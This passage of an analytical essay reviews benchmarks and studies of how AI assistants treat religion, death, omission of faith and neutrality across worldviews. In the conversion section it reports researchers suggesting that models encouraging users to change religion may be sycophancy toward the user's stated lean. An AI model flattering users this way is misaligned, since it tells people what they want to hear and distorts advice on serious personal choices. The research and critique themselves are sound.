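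A rival benchmark from MIT leaves faith out. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scores ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations on 809 measures of psychological, physical and social effects, including "agency and purpose". The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests of beneficial behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for it. The researchers describe their three domains as non-exhaustive, so they aren't claiming that faith doesn't matter. Even so, a developer who trained for high scores on both benchmarks would face a conflict, because telling the successful but empty user that God has given them a vocation could gain points on Gloo's Christian version and might lose points for agency on MIT's.

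### Advice about death

Assumptions about death matter most when a person is dying or afraid of dying, but much of the research concerns related questions. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), one of the few direct tests on assisted dying, asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash whether the law should punish assisted suicide. Both answered yes in Japanese and no in English, and they leaned heavily towards no in Spanish and French. Japanese law does punish it, so the models may have learned the law along with the language. These models are small and outdated, and a question about legislation calls for a different kind of answer than a man needs when he asks whether ending his life early would wrong his children.

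Studies of medical ethics come closer to such choices but are mostly about what a doctor should do. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 dilemmas, typically about 18 words long, and required a yes or no answer to each. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. This agreement could reflect shared values, but it doesn't show what the models value about dying, because the four categories of dilemma don't separate decisions about dying from other clinical practice and a yes meant something different in each case.

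*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often gave biased answers to questions designed to elicit them, including questions about where patients of different ethnicities and ages would prefer to die. An assistant that guesses dying patients' wishes from their background may be wrong about their beliefs as well as where they want to die.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether models' moral judgements are consistent, includes a case on which the accounts of well-being conflict. A mother with late-stage dementia is dying and terrified, and a comforting lie would calm her. A hedonist has little reason to object to the lie, but someone who thinks contact with the truth is good in itself has a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one. One argument in the study is that kindness can override honesty once she can no longer use the information.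 An assistant that accepts this argument in her case would have to explain why it wouldn't also tell a terrified but lucid patient that heaven is certain.

Epicurus argued that fearing death is unreasonable, because once we are dead there is nobody left for death to harm. Thomas Nagel replied that death harms us by depriving us of the good things more life would have brought. A Christian might agree that the fear is natural and answer it with the hope of resurrection. Breathing exercises and a referral to a counsellor can help someone who holds any of these views, but an assistant that offers only those treats the fear as a symptom without discussing death itself.

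The same disagreement affects advice about living much longer. If death is bad because it deprives us of good things, a treatment that let people live to 300 would be a great benefit for as long as the good things lasted. Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would become unbearably dull, and some religious people would see wanting one as refusing to accept being human. If a user asks whether to hope for such a treatment, an assistant that discusses only its cost and feasibility assumes that more life is worth having.

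Belief in an afterlife would change the advice in each of these cases. For someone who expects to see their family again, death doesn't end every good thing, and a promise of reunion isn't a lie. Answers from the small, older models that Kim and colleagues surveyed leaned against life after death. Researchers could test what current assistants assume by sending them the same message from a frightened patient several times, with and without a mention of the patient's faith, and comparing the reasons for comfort in the replies.

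## Omission: answers that leave religion out

An assistant that suggests marking the anniversary of a death with a walk, a meal and a donation, but never a Mass or a prayer, hasn't said anything false or unkind. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* calls such gaps omissive bias when they are systematic, meaning that a model regularly fails to mention a perspective that is relevant to the question. The idea has roots in media studies. In 1976, George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that appearing on television signals that a group exists socially, and that absence amounts to erasing it. (Psychologists use the similar term "omission bias" for something else, a preference for inaction over action.)

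Omission differs from hostility and stereotyping, which both require the assistant to say something about a religion. Warning a user off the Jehovah's Witnesses, as many assistants did in a separate study of religious conversion by the same researchers, is closer to hostility. CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from a University of Washington research centre, gives an example of stereotyping, in which models wrote easier sermons for evangelical pastors than for rabbis and imams. Users can see a refusal, as when Claude wouldn't say whether it believed in God, but an omission leaves them with a full, friendly answer and no sign that anything is missing.

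Every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said. The advice about the anniversary also omits Stoicism and astrology. To call any of these omissions a bias, researchers need a standard for what the answer should have included. That standard could be what people expect to hear, what users want, what experts in a tradition would add, or what helps. These can conflict, as when a widow expects her neighbours to talk about heaven and dreads it, but finds years later that it helped.

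### The AllFaith benchmark

The AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, published in May 2026, uses people's expectations as its standard. Four American universities created it together as the Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) lists their religious affiliations as Latter-day Saint for Brigham Young University (BYU), Baptist for Baylor, Catholic for Notre Dame and Jewish for Yeshiva.

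To build the benchmark, the researchers extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Two language models cut these to about 1,100 that raised serious personal or moral issues without mentioning religion. The team picked 205 of those by hand, added 138 from the consortium and other faith-related sources, and kept 150 of the combined 343. In the final set, 109 questions came from real chats and 26 from Latter-day Saint materials.

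The researchers asked 27 models each question once, with no instructions and no information about the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (predominantly religious). For the main results, the researchers counted any score above 0 as 1, so an answer that mentioned prayer or a rabbi once in passing counted the same as a predominantly religious one.

The average was 0.084, which means that about 340 of the 4,050 answers mentioned religion. Vigliarolo (2026) reports in *AIs don't like religion* that only 2% of answers made a "meaningful" reference to it. Most models scored close to 0.1. Grok 4.20 was the exception, but even it mentioned religion in less than 30% of its answers, according to the consortium's leaderboard. Differences among the other models are too small to conclude much from, because a model that scores 0.10 mentioned religion in only four or five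 more answers than one that scores 0.07.

### A year of mistakes

In one of the 150 questions, a user who thought they had "made a lot of mistakes in the past year" asked what to do. GPT-5.4 told the user to write the mistakes down and sort them into things to fix, people to apologise to and things that nobody can change. It explained what a good apology contains, suggested a short rulebook for the coming year, and added that making many mistakes doesn't make someone a failure.

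That is good advice, and most of it would suit a believer too. The researchers object that it leaves out confession, repentance, absolution and religious forgiveness, which exist for this situation. Their objection is reasonable, because the user may want forgiveness from someone with the authority to give it, and a rulebook can't provide that. But the question doesn't show whether the user wants this, and a person who missed some deadlines would find an offer of absolution strange.

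The answer also ends by recommending "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor" if the mistakes involve serious harm or shame. A spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader, and under the judge's instructions a passing mention in a list of options should score 1, but the researchers give this answer as an example of a 0. If the judge often missed such mentions, the true rate is higher than 8%.

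The rules are also unclear about meditation. The paper lists it as a religious practice that earns full marks, but elsewhere criticizes models for suggesting it instead of prayer. The judge's instructions don't mention meditation.

Even a perfect judge would reward some answers that do little for religious users. In slides by CEFE-AI (2026), a long answer about happiness gets the top score because it "includes a reference to Buddhism". The reference is a remark that a certain kind of peace is central to Buddhism, Stoicism and many contemplative traditions. A developer could score 100% by adding "or a faith leader" to every list of people to talk to.

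### How the researchers chose the questions

The models that filtered the chats had instructions to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion, spirituality or some other ultimate belief. The benchmark therefore starts from the assumption that religion belongs in these answers, and its results can't count as evidence for that assumption.

The second selection matters more for the 8% figure. The researchers kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did, and dropped the other 193. The 8% is therefore the rate on questions chosen partly because the models had left religion out. The omission is real, since models rarely mentioned religion in the larger set either. Picking hard cases is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often assistants mention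 religion when people ask for advice.

Another of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the evidence. The researchers count this as an omission because the answer leaves out creation narratives and the long dialogue between cosmology and faith. The filter for chat questions would have removed this question as factual, so it presumably came from one of the other sources. The age of the universe isn't a contested existential question. Many devout people would give the same answer as GPT-5.4, and adding Genesis to it would change the subject.

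### What the survey measured

The researchers surveyed 1,125 American adults to find out what people expect. Each rated ten of the 343 questions, for a total of 11,250 ratings, or about 33 per question. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") through 3 ("maybe") to 5 ("definitely yes").

The survey asked people whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. It told them that the questions might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people" and didn't ask about chatbots. An atheist in a small Texas town might well answer "definitely yes" because her neighbours are religious, even if she doesn't want to hear about religion from them, let alone from an assistant. Asking what people expect rather than what they want may be why "How old is the universe?" scored slightly higher for expected religion than the question about a year of mistakes (0.65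 against 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1).

When people rated whether they expected religion to come up in such answers, the average was about 3, or "maybe". BYU made a stronger claim in a press release, saying that "most people expect religious perspectives" in them. An average of "maybe" could mean that nearly everyone thinks religion might come up, or that half are sure it will and half are sure it won't. The actual ratings seem to fall between these two patterns. People who were more religious expected religion considerably more often, but non-religious people also gave moderate ratings.

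People's expectations were only weakly correlated with how often models mentioned religion (0.257 across the questions), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The researchers take this as a sign that models fail to detect when religion is relevant. They may be right, but people's average ratings varied little from one question to the next, and an average of 33 ratings is imprecise, so even a model that tracked expectations well would have been unlikely to show a high correlation.

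### Whether grief scores high or low

The paper's results section lists grief among the themes where models mention religion most, but its discussion section lists grief among those where they mention it least. The discussion section concludes that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy rather than a help in daily life, and the abstract and much of the press coverage repeat that conclusion.

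Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives figures for three of the themes.

| Theme | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

Models mentioned religion in 5% to 16% of answers, depending on the theme. Grief had the highest rate, so the results section is right about the benchmark. The discussion uses different category names and may describe the full set of 343 questions. Either way, the benchmark doesn't support the claim that models mention religion mainly on abstract topics. Grief's lead is uncertain, though, because the theme has only ten questions, and a single question on which every model mentioned religion would add 10 points to its rate.

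The two columns also measure different things, as the researchers acknowledge. If 59% of people expect religion in an answer about grief, that doesn't mean 59% of answers should include it. An assistant could reasonably mention religion every time, since most people expect it, or ask first and mention it only to people who say they want it.

### The argument from silence

The researchers worry that if assistants never raise religion, it will slowly disappear from the conversations in which people work out how to live. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

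1. Many people ask assistants how to cope with grief, guilt or a failing marriage.
2. The answers rarely mention religion.
3. People who rely on such answers come to think that whatever they leave out is irrelevant to the problem.
4. Someone who thinks religion is irrelevant to grief, guilt and marriage has a secular view of them.
5. Assistants that leave religion out therefore make their users more secular.

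The first premise is true, and believers are among those asking. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that the more religious they were, the more open they were to moral advice from chatbots. This seemed to be mainly because religious people seek moral advice from more sources in general. That makes the third premise less likely to hold for them, because someone who also asks her sister and friends is less likely to forget about prayer when an assistant doesn't mention it. People with nobody else to ask would be most at risk of forgetting it.

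The second premise holds, with the reservations above about the exact rate. The third has the least evidence. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) quotes the sociologist Christopher Helland, who expects assistants to influence belief more as people use them repeatedly and come to trust them. That is plausible, but the AllFaith study measured answers and expectations, not what happens to users afterwards.

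The third premise is also more convincing for some omissions than for others. David Wingate, the BYU computer scientist who led the study, describes answers that tell users to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but never to a pastor, rabbi or imam. Readers expect such a list to include the obvious choices, so they could fairly conclude that clergy aren't among them. The answer about the age of the universe doesn't support a similar conclusion, just as a cookbook that doesn't mention grace before meals doesn't suggest that grace is pointless.

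The fourth premise depends on what "secular" means. A secular hospital takes no position on God and has a chaplain for patients who want one. In a stronger sense, secularism is the view that people should deal with guilt and death without religion. An assistant that leaves religion out might teach the stronger view, or it might be like a nurse who waits for the patient to bring up religion. In an interview for the Sinai and Synapses podcast, Wingate said that the secular rationalist position is principled but not neutral. That is true of the stronger view, but an assistant that only waits for the user to raise religion isn't committed to that view.

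### Preaching and asking

One reply is that religion nobody asked for feels like preaching, and that for some users it would be worse. A man who asks how to get over his depression after his parents threw him out for being gay may not want to hear about the comforts of church. But an answer can say that some people find help in prayer without telling the user to pray, and the benchmark gives full marks for that. A devout user might still dislike such an answer because it makes prayer sound like a coping technique.

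Vigliarolo replies that users who want a Christian or Buddhist perspective can ask for one and will get it. Wadsworth (2026) reports in *AI and Benchmarks* that Michael Graham, who runs a Christian benchmark for AI, similarly advises users to add a sentence asking for answers in line with their tradition's founding documents, or to save that request as a standing instruction.

Users can ask for a religious perspective, but that option mostly helps people who already know they want one. A woman who stopped going to Mass twenty years ago may not think of talking to a priest about her guilt, though she might be glad of the suggestion. Users can ask for a therapist's perspective too, yet assistants offer that one without being asked. Therapy is open to everyone, whereas prayer makes sense only to believers. That is a fair difference, but other forms of religious support don't require belief.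 A hospital chaplain will sit with an atheist, and a congregation may bring meals to a neighbour who has never been inside the building.

### Offering a religious perspective

The researchers say the assistant shouldn't assume that the user is religious, but where religion is relevant, it could mention religion as one possible source of help or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. Wingate would be content with one sentence at the end of an answer about grief, saying that there are also religious perspectives and offering to explore them. Wingate's other reason for mentioning religion is that assistants can make people more isolated, and mentioning their religious community might send them back to people who know them.

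The offer seems right for grief and guilt, since it takes a secular user a few seconds to read and a believer may gain a good deal from it. But it would irritate people if it came at the end of every answer, and they would soon stop reading it, as they do with advice to consult a doctor.

If an assistant offers to discuss religion based on the topic alone, everyone who asks about a death will get the same sentence. A clear sign from the user, such as a mention of a funeral Mass, is a better reason to make the offer. Guessing the user's religion from a name or a country would bring back stereotyping, so asking is safer.

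AllFaith can't show whether a model manages this, because it gives the model nothing to go on except the topic. Wingate compares the set-up to walking into a library and asking a stranger for something on grief. The consortium plans a second phase that includes information about the user. A simple measure would be:

responsiveness = P(mention | sign of faith) − P(mention | no sign)

The researchers would send the same message with and without a phrase such as "our pastor did the service", then compare how often the answers mention religion. A model that added a line about faith to every answer would score 100% on AllFaith and zero on this measure. One that mentioned religion in 80% of answers with the phrase and 15% without it would score 65 points. The measure still wouldn't show whether mentioning religion improves the advice. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives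 in Ethical Questions* (2026) points out that the AllFaith study didn't test this. To find out, researchers would have to give bereaved people of different beliefs both kinds of answer and ask them later which had helped.

Developers could also decide the matter openly. The researchers found almost no mention of religion in Claude's constitution or in OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, and inferred that the omission emerged from training without anyone choosing it. Wingate would accept a different policy from the one CEFE-AI favours, as long as it was deliberate and written down. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". That statement doesn't settle whether Claude should bring up religion with a user who hasn't.

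### What else answers leave out

Researchers could use the same method to look for other omissions, such as atheist consolation. Advice to keep a journal and see friends is secular, but a believer could give it too. If a mother fears that her child's death was a punishment, an atheist might tell her that nobody planned it and nobody was judging her. Some people find great relief in that thought, but an assistant that avoids offending believers may never offer it.

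The AllFaith study may also overlook ancestral and indigenous practices, such as leaving food at a grave, keeping a dead grandfather's place at the table, or asking an elder to lead a ceremony. Its survey and the judge's instructions illustrate religion with God, commandments, prayer, repentance, holy texts, pastors, bishops and imams. The judge might still recognise an offering to an ancestor, but most of the examples come from Christianity, Judaism and Islam. Fauria quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane, who traces the habit of treating religion as a "rule book" to those scriptural traditions. The Wild Hunt, which covers Pagan news, notes that the study didn't check whether Pagan, Indigenous, Hindu or Buddhist traditions appeared in the answers.

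Adding more examples to the judge's instructions would be easy, but the survey's reliance on average expectations is a deeper problem. Few Americans would expect an answer about grief to mention offerings to ancestors, so leaving them out would hardly register as a mismatch. People expect what they have heard before, so a practice that films, schools and newspapers have always ignored will score low. A standard based on average expectations will therefore tend to miss the omission of a small minority's religion, though it can detect the omission of a majority's.

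Heather Miller Rubens, executive director of the interfaith organisation ICJS, wants 25 to 50 scholars, clergy and lay leaders to evaluate assistants' answers about religion, and may also ask them what each answer left out. They could notice when an answer omits a practice that hardly anyone in a national survey has heard of, if someone on the panel knows it. ICJS specialises in Islam, Christianity and Judaism, and Rubens hopes other organisations will build benchmarks for the traditions it doesn't cover.

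## Neutrality: treating rival worldviews alike

An assistant that does bring up religion can still favour one religion over another, or treat atheism differently from religion. Developers often promise neutrality, which means not favouring one worldview over another. Political philosophers have debated this ideal for decades, mostly as it applies to the state. They hold states to three different standards of neutrality, and an assistant's answer can meet one but fail another.

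### Aim, justification and effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished a state's aims from the effects of its policies. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. Rawls accepted that standard but thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because any set of laws and schools will help some ways of life gain followers while others decline.

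Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), called a state neutral in justification if it can defend its decisions without claiming that one view of the good life is better than another. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defined neutrality by effects rather than reasons. He took it to mean helping or hindering rivals equally, and pointed out that it comes in degrees. Raz didn't want governments to pursue it, because he thought they should support ways of life that are worth living.

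Suppose a widow asks whether to give her husband, a lapsed Catholic, a funeral Mass or a secular ceremony. The assistant compares cost, timing and which relatives would come, and concludes that the secular ceremony is the better choice. The answer is neutral in aim if the developer didn't intend to promote secular funerals. It is also neutral in justification, since Catholics and atheists both care about money and about having the family there. But it isn't neutral in effect if thousands of widows get similar comparisons and more of them choose secular ceremonies as a result. If the assistant had instead recommended the secular ceremony on the grounds that funerals are only for the living, its answer would not have been neutral in justification either, whatever the developer intended.

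Neutral justification, which keeps to reasons that everyone accepts, can produce omissive bias. For a devout Catholic, the main reason for a Mass is that prayer helps the dead, and the comparison leaves that out. The assistant could avoid this bias by reporting what Catholics believe about prayer for the dead without relying on that belief in a recommendation.

### From states to assistants

Rawls wrote about states because a state forces people to obey its laws and pay for them, and most people can't easily leave. But nobody has to use a particular assistant, and a Catholic publisher does nothing wrong by printing only Catholic books. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Rawls' definition and states that the same principles apply to private developers, but it doesn't defend that claim. It also points out that American free-speech law protects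 companies' decisions about content.

Unlike a Catholic publisher's readers, who know what they are buying, a user who asks an assistant for help with a funeral cannot see which assumptions the model learned in training. Users also have less choice than readers, who can try another publisher. Five companies have more than 95% of the world market for AI, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), and many of their models give similar answers on surveys of values.

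Companies have also advertised neutrality. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of how AI systems treat their makers' controversies, notes that xAI describes Grok as meant to be "politically neutral". Whatever its general duties to users, a company should provide what it advertises.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) justifies neutrality as a way to keep the trust of both sides in a conflict, as a mediator must. This justification suits companies better than Rawls' does. On this view, an openly Catholic assistant would be fine as long as there are some widely used assistants that both Catholics and atheists trust. But trust is a poor measure of fairness. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect), so a devout user and a militant atheist might both reject an answer that treated them equally.

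A standard of neutrality meant for states can also apply to AI when governments buy or regulate it. In July 2025 the White House told its AI suppliers that their systems must be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of a biased ideology. Social Science Space's *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) argues that it is contradictory to demand unbiased AI while dictating how it should discuss a disputed subject. A government that required neutrality about religion would have the same problem, because officials would have to decide which answers about God count as biased. Rawls' standard would apply to that decision without being extended to companies.

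### Asking twenty models about changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether assistants treat religions equally by asking them about conversion. They used 14 identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shiite, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. In each prompt, a user who had belonged to one group for their "entire life" felt drawn towards another and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 identities make 182 ordered pairs, so testing 20 models produced 3,640 answers.

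GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4 came within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. The rating instructions described the task as detecting bias, and the human raters had bias in mind too, which may have affected both sets of scores.

To see how the researchers measured unequal treatment, take an invented model and only three identities. The table shows its rating for each change.

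| | To Catholic | To Buddhist | To atheist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From Catholic** | | 3 | 3 |
| **From Buddhist** | 6 | | 4 |
| **From atheist** | 5 | 4 | |

For each identity r, J is the average rating for joining it and L is the average rating for leaving it. The model's asymmetry is the average gap between them, ignoring the sign:

asymmetry = (1/R) · Σ |J(r) − L(r)|

Joining Catholicism has an average score of 5.5 and leaving it has an average of 3, a gap of 2.5. For Buddhism the averages are 3.5 and 5, a gap of 1.5, and for atheism they are 3.5 and 4.5, a gap of 1. The asymmetry is the sum of these gaps divided by the number of identities, R, so it is 5 divided by 3, or about 1.7. A model that gave every change a 2 would have an asymmetry of zero even though it discouraged everyone, so the researchers also measured how supportive each model was overall.

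In the example, Buddhism and atheism both appear disfavoured, with lower scores for joining than for leaving. This is only because the model favours Catholicism, and it treats moves between Buddhism and atheism identically. The same applies to the real results, where every answer counts once as joining and once as leaving, so the preferences across all 14 identities must add up to zero. If models favour some religions, others will appear disfavoured even if no model is biased against them.

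### Catholics, Jehovah's Witnesses and atheists

All 20 models supported joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, and all 20 supported leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. Averaged over the models, Bahá'ís and Sikhs also ranked high, while atheists and agnostics ranked near the bottom with Jehovah's Witnesses.

That ranking obscures a large difference between Jehovah's Witnesses and atheism. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses but only 17% lower for atheism. The odds that it would encourage leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism. The models were fairly willing to encourage people to become atheists and atheists to find a faith, but they steered people away from the Witnesses. The result also makes it harder to describe assistants simply as secular advisers,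 since a model that rarely mentions religion in everyday advice may still encourage an atheist who feels drawn to it.

Averages over models can mislead too. Buddhism's average is almost perfectly balanced only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. Religion News Service reports that Grok leaned towards atheists and against Muslims, while GPT leaned towards Muslims and against atheists.

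Anthropic's models discouraged change on average, and every other company's models encouraged it. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the encouragement may be sycophancy, since the user has already said which way they lean. They consider either policy defensible if a model applies it to everyone. Of the six models they examined most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the religions most evenly. It could still be blunt, and told a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that the organisation had "serious documented problems".

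Grok 4.20 had by far the highest asymmetry. It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that a lasting attraction "may be what Christians call grace". It recommended "ruthless honesty and prayer" to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism, and warned against spiritual tourism. GPT-5.4 scored the first answer 7 and the second 2.

The pattern held in a smaller test with three models and four identities, in which users had already decided to convert, had never been very devout, or had their family's support. The model, alone or in combination with the religions involved, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores, so the researchers infer that the later stages of training probably shape these preferences. This evidence is limited because pretraining could also explain the differences between models. Companies pretrain on different web text, and reward models built on different base models keep different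 leanings even after identical preference training.

### When unequal answers are fair

Israelsen and colleagues don't call the asymmetries bias, because religions differ in ways that a good adviser would mention. Some demand much more of members than others, some don't seek converts, and some cut off people who leave. When GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant that Jehovah's Witnesses practise shunning, it gave information that anyone about to join would want. An adviser could treat all religions alike by describing them as equally easy to leave, but that would mislead people.

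However, what people lose by leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses can explain why the models were cautious about joining, but not why they tended to encourage a lifelong member to leave. A lifelong Witness who leaves will be shunned, perhaps by her parents and children, so an adviser who considered only that loss would be cautious about leaving too. The models' encouragement seems to rest on a judgement that life as a Witness is bad enough to justify the loss. That may be correct, but it is a judgement about how to live, and a devout Witness would reject it.

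Some of the answers also give reasons that fail the standard of neutral justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro encouraged an agnostic to become a mainline Protestant partly because such churches emphasise "social justice, community service, and inclusivity over rigid dogma". An evangelical would object that this praises a church for how little it asks people to believe. The same model told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith that the change would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Bahá'ís teach that the great religions share one source, but many Christians and Muslims deny it. A model that described every conversion this way would score as perfectly symmetrical while teaching everyone that the religions are compatible.

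To separate fair warnings from prejudice, researchers could describe a religion without naming it, stating only what it requires of members and what happens to those who leave. They could then compare the answers with those for the named religion. If models discourage people just as strongly from joining an unnamed group that shuns former members, the warning is about shunning. If adding the name lowers the score further, the models are responding to something beyond the practices described.

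### What developers have written down

When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, it encouraged thoughtful answers on politically or culturally sensitive subjects "without promoting any particular agenda". That version's rules include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

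These rules are defaults, which users can change. Context alone can change the weakest ones. In OpenAI's (2025) example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. A user who mentions her pastor hasn't asked for a Christian answer, so the model should still describe the afterlife as something people disagree about. If she asks for an answer from within her faith, it can give one.

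OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation, "to intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT. A secular lean that the model had learned from its example answers wouldn't break this promise, because nobody intended the lean and it didn't come from a system message.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update changed the guidance for teenagers and for false or unsupported premises, among other things. The listed changes don't include the rule on objectivity, but the guidance on premises could affect religious users. If a widow writes that her husband is watching over her, an atheist might call that an unsupported premise. Under an October 2025 update, which added signs of delusion and mania to the section on self-harm, the model should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing "ungrounded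 beliefs". To apply either rule, developers have to distinguish faith from delusion, which requires some view of religion.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, whose roles call for fairness and "professional reticence". By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If asked for its view, it may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be able to argue for a position in words that the people who hold it would recognise. It should not present false balance where the evidence is clear. One reason Anthropic gives for restraint is that Claude talks to so many people. Nudging them towards its own views could change a society in a way that one person's opinions could not.

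The two companies would answer "Does God exist?" similarly, by setting out the main positions. OpenAI calls this standard objectivity, which works best when there are facts to report. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the political neutrality of two encyclopedias, borrows a similar standard from Wikipedia, under which a neutral article must present significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". Applying that standard to God requires deciding whose views to count. About three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, while most academic philosophers lean towards atheism, so an answer in proportion to one group's views would look lopsided to the other.

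Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested even-handedness on politics by sending models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 95% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%. A later Grok was the outlier on conversion, so a good result on politics may not carry over to religion. Anthropic could easily adapt the method to religion, for example by asking for one eulogy that promises a reunion in heaven and another that treats death as final, then comparing how much care went into each.

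### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, write that making a model neutral may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve". They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Western models were more positive than others about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Ratings also differed by language and by the company that made the model.

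In a preprint, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) treat these differences as empirical support for the view that neutrality is itself culturally defined. But if the models all differ, at most one can be neutral, and a neutral position could still exist even if none of them holds it. To show that no such position exists, they need the philosophical argument, for which they cite Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe would rather have rival ideologies compete openly than have one position presented as neutral. Buyl and colleagues accordingly recommend transparency and competition between models over laws that enforce neutrality, which they think governments could abuse.

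Fisher and colleagues argue in more detail that neutrality is impossible. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already favours people who hold them. The middle of a spectrum is also a position. Agnosticism, for example, lies between theism and atheism, but it is a view that both sides reject. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether an assistant is neutral, because intentions are hidden and consequences are hard to predict.

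These points don't count equally against all three standards. Silence helps the stronger side, which is a problem for neutrality of effect, but Rawls had already given up that standard. It doesn't show that a developer must intend to favour anyone. The point about tolerance is true, but a referee who insists on the rules of football can still be neutral between the teams. Believers who think that false doctrine endangers souls may not accept the rules, and an assistant can't be neutral between them and everyone who wants a fair hearing for all faiths. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

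### Approximating it

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should approximate neutrality, and cites Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The paper describes eight techniques for political questions, which the table applies to "What happens after we die?"

| Technique | What an assistant or developer would do |
|---|---|
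| Refusal | Decline to discuss the question |
| Avoidance | Give a related fact, such as how many people believe in an afterlife |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out the main religious and secular views |
| Output transparency | Give one view and label it, for example as naturalist |
| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same kind of answer, whatever their faith |
| Reflective neutrality | Give a Muslim a Muslim answer and an atheist an atheist one |
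| System transparency | Publish how the model tends to lean on such questions |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let users choose among assistants with different leanings |

Each approach has a drawback. Refusal treats everyone alike but leaves a frightened patient without an answer. Labelling a model's bias doesn't remove its influence, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a model can sway people who know it is biased. Offering a choice of assistants works only if the assistants differ and users know how they differ.

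The larger difficulty is that the techniques approximate different kinds of neutrality. Uniform neutrality ignores the user's faith, while reflective neutrality follows it. Before developers can make an assistant more neutral, they have to decide whether equal treatment means the same answer for everyone or an equally fitting answer for each person. Reflective neutrality also doesn't help a user who is deciding between two faiths, because the user has no settled belief for the assistant to reflect.

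Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o presented several views on 99% of the political opinion questions, while DeepSeek R1 took a side on 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes carried balance too far. On questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several views 69% of the time and avoided answering 17% of the time. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the responses, and people agreed with its labels on 75% of a small sample.

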